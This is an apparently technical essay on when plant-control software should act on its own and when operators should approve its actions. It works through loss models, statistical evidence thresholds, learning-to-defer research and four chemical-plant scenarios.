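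Inagaki (1995), in *Situation-Adaptive Responsibility Allocation for Human-Centered Automation*, argued that it is unwise to insist on human control in every situation and that responsibility should shift as the situation changes. He reached this conclusion with a probabilistic model that included how fast the process moves, how well the person understands the situation and how far they distrust warnings. Itoh, Inagaki and Moray (1999), in *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety*, thought such automation necessary for safety but were not sure that people would accept it.

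A wrong rejection can also do far more harm than the 10 units assumed here. In *Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines*, Inagaki (2005) describes the collision-avoidance system on airliners, which instructs one crew to climb and the other to descend. In 2002 two aircraft collided over southern Germany after one crew obeyed an instruction to descend and the other descended against its system's instruction to climb. If software coordinates changes in two connected units of a plant, an operator who rejects only one change may leave the plant worse off than if neither had been made.

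Finally, the model only shows which of two arrangements is better. If a wrong action causes a loss of 10,000 units, approval is far better than autonomy at 99% accuracy, but uncaught errors still cause an average loss of 43 units per diagnosis. A plant that can't accept that loss needs protection that works regardless of what the software and the operator decide.

### How much evidence does autonomy need?

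A supplier may report that its system has never made a mistake. What that is worth depends on how many cases it has handled. If the true error rate is *e*, the chance of no errors in *n* independent cases is (1 − e)ⁿ. The highest error rate that still gives a faultless record at least 5% of the time is approximately:

95% upper bound on the error rate = 3 / n

A system that gets 30 diagnoses right in a row could still have an error rate of 10%. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes 300 correct diagnoses in a row, or about 475 diagnoses in total if one of them is wrong.

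Under the loss model, autonomy beats approval in the example only if the error rate is below about 4.4%. By this rule, showing that takes about 70 error-free cases. If the loss from a wrong action is 1,000 units instead of 100, it takes about 680 cases, and at 10,000 units it takes about 6,800.

Calculating a bound on the failure rate from the number of test runs assumes that the runs are independent. Alhazmi's best configuration kept the simulated Tennessee Eastman plant within its limits in all 39 runs, which gives an upper bound of about 8% on its failure rate. But those runs covered only 13 scenarios. If repeating a scenario with different measurement noise adds almost no information, the bound is above 20%.

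The cases also have to involve faults comparable to the one being assessed. Three hundred correct diagnoses of pump failures are little evidence that the software can diagnose sticking valves. A plant with two sticking cooling valves a year would need 150 years to collect 300 cases. Fifty similar plants with the same software could collect them in three years, provided that they shared their records and the supplier didn't change the model during that time. A simulator can generate cases much faster, but only for faults that someone has modelled.

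A plant can gather this evidence while operators still approve every action. It has to record the software's diagnosis when the alarm goes off and later compare it with what the technician found, not with what the operator approved. For many rare and dangerous faults, the plant will never reach the required number, so autonomy can be justified only if the action is safe even when the diagnosis is wrong.

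### Systems that learn when to hand over

So far the arrangement has depended on the type of diagnosis. Learning to defer is a family of methods that decide case by case. They train a system both to diagnose and to choose which cases go to a person. In the standard version, which Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, set out before extending it, the best rule is to hand over a case when:

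chance that the person is right on this case ≥ the system's probability for its own best answer

If the software gives sensor drift a 60% probability, and operators are right about 75% of the time on similar readings, the case goes to the operator. If the software gives drift a 90% probability, it makes the diagnosis without the operator.

To learn this, the system needs past cases that record the readings, the true cause and the person's diagnosis. Few plants are likely to have such records for serious faults, although simulator sessions could supply some. Training adds "hand over" to the possible answers and rewards it when the person was right. The standard method counts every mistake equally and ignores delay, so a plant would have to add *L* and *D*.

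Most of these methods assume that the person is equally reliable all day. Mou and colleagues cite a study in which 197 radiologists correctly cleared 83% of healthy breast scans in the early morning but only 72% in the late morning. Their system learns how an expert's accuracy changes over a session and tracks whether recent answers were right. In a photo-sorting task, it raised the joint accuracy of person and machine from 90.4% to 93.7% with an expert whose accuracy dropped sharply, and from 93.9% to 94.8% with a steadier one.

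The experts were simulated, with accuracy curves taken from real people. Replaying those people's actual answers gave similar gains, though the smallest could have been due to chance. Most of the benefit came from the learned pattern, and withholding all feedback on recent answers lowered performance by at most 0.36 points. A control room may have no such stable pattern. In the capsule simulation, sleepy students caught more wrong diagnoses than rested ones, so a system designed to treat night shifts as unreliable would have taken cases away from the better checkers. A system that seldom hands over cases also can't detect when the person has recovered.

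The choice of which cases to hand to people can itself make them less accurate. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) showed that three deferral methods hand over a disproportionate share of rare cases. When the methods deferred about 10% of all chest X-rays, they deferred 38–48% of those with the rare condition. This sounds desirable for a plant, because unfamiliar faults would go to the operator.

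But the researchers then asked 226 people to classify 150 images of galaxies as smooth or not. People classified 72% of the smooth galaxies correctly when half their images were smooth, but only 62% when nine in ten were. They seem to have expected a more even mix and begun to doubt correct answers after giving the same one many times in a row. These were online participants who received no feedback, but an operator who sees only sticking valves may also start to doubt that the next valve is sticking, so a plant should measure *d* on the cases the system hands over.

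Handing over control also requires a reliable way to tell when the software is likely to be wrong. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, sent questions to people or to GPT-5-mini according to how confident each was. The questions covered general knowledge, long documents and spotting deception. The combination answered 69.3% correctly, compared with 68.9% for the model alone. The model was wrong and the people right on only 8.9% of the questions, and the model's confidence did little to identify them.

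Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) studied how to divide fact-checking between people and an AI in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. Their best policy let the AI decide when it was confident and sent the statements it was unsure about to people. This clearly beat the AI alone. People had done worse than the AI on the cases where it was confident, mostly because they trusted their own judgement too much. On the uncertain cases, showing people the AI's estimate made almost no difference.

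If that holds in a control room, the software could pass an uncertain fault to the operator with the relevant readings but no diagnosis. The operator would have no wrong suggestion to follow, and would lose little by not seeing a weak one. However, the participants were members of the public judging true-or-false statements, and an operator may gain more from a list of candidate causes.

A fault can also be sent to someone other than the operator. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) reviews earlier methods that choose among several experts. A plant could use one to send an unusual vibration to the maintenance engineer and an unusual temperature to the control room. None of the experiments described here involved people running a process, so a plant would be wise to start with fixed rules and let a learned system propose changes to them.

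### Four cases

Four factors help to estimate the model's variables when data are poor. The time available determines *D*, and how easily the plant can reverse the action largely determines *L*. A new type of fault lowers *p* and makes it harder to measure. If someone on site can find out things that no sensor records, *d* can be much higher.

| | Time | Can the plant reverse the action? | Novelty | Information off the sensors |
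|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runaway, 90 seconds left | Too short for approval | Yes, at the cost of a shutdown | Doesn't matter, the response is the same | Would arrive too late |
| Slow fouling | Days or weeks | Small feed cuts yes, a cleaning stop no | Low | Cleaning history, production plans |
| Conflicting sensors | Minutes to hours | Depends on which sensor is wrong | Often unclear | Often decisive |
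| Restart after a trip | As long as the plant is willing to stay shut | Hardly, once material is flowing | High | Essential |

If a reactor is 90 seconds from a runaway, the ordinary trip should shut it down without waiting for anyone's approval. In the formaldehyde experiments, even participants with AI advice took one to two minutes on average to make their first correct move. If a shutdown costs 20 units and a runaway costs 10,000, shutting down is better whenever the chance of a real runaway is above 0.2%. The plant could also let an AI system start the shutdown earlier than the trip would.

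The operator should learn of the shutdown as it happens. For emergencies like this, Inagaki and colleagues added a level to the usual scale of automation at which the machine acts at once and tells the person what it is doing. If there are a few minutes to respond, the system can warn the operator first and take over only if the operator doesn't act. Inagaki's 2005 lecture describes a combat aircraft system that does this when the pilot needs to pull up.

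Slow fouling can require two decisions, whether to trim the feed and whether to stop the unit for cleaning. Suppose the software proposes a 1% trim, and a needless trim costs 2 units, a wrongly rejected one costs 1 and interrupting the operator costs 0.5. At 83% accuracy, requiring approval would save 0.19 units and cost 0.54, so the software can make the change itself. If a needless stop costs 200 units, approval saves about 19 and costs less than 1, and there is plenty of time to get it, so a person should approve the stop. That person should know when the exchanger was last cleaned and which orders are due.

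Small automatic changes need a limit on their total. In Alhazmi's tests, a series of individually acceptable changes drained a vessel. Automatic adjustments could also hide fouling until the reactor has no cooling left in reserve. A plant might let the software cut the feed by a total of 5% and require an operator's approval for any further cut.

When two thermometers in the reactor disagree, the software may be little better than chance at identifying the faulty one. An operator who sees only the same two readings may do no better, so approval from the control room adds little. New evidence helps, such as a field operator's reading of a local gauge or the news that a technician replaced one of the sensors that morning. Suppose the software is right half the time, each error causes a loss of 100 units, the field check catches 90% of the errors, and waiting for it causes a loss of 8 units.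 On average, the check would prevent a loss of 45 units and add a loss of about 8.

If the reactor might not stay safe for the ten minutes this takes, the software can provisionally cut the feed, as if the higher reading were correct. If only two or three minutes remain, the field check is skipped and the response is based on the higher reading.

The case for human approval is strongest when restarting after a trip. The plant is already in a safe state, so the only loss from waiting is production. A wrong restart is hard to undo, as Texas City and Marshall showed. The software may have learned from normal operation, which a start-up doesn't resemble, and the trip may have damaged something that no sensor covers.

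Suppose a bad restart costs 10,000 units, the software is right 99% of the time and an hour's delay costs 20 units. If people catch 57% of the bad restarts (*d* = 0.57), requiring their approval saves 57 units and costs about 20.5. If they catch only 20%, it saves 20 units, which is less than it costs. At Marshall, people approved the restarts twice based on a theory that nobody had checked at the pipe. Approval should therefore depend on evidence from outside the control room: a technician's finding on what caused the trip, an inspection of the equipment, and a comparison of inflow and outflow during the first minutes. A restart should also require the software's approval, so that neither the software nor a person can start the plant alone.
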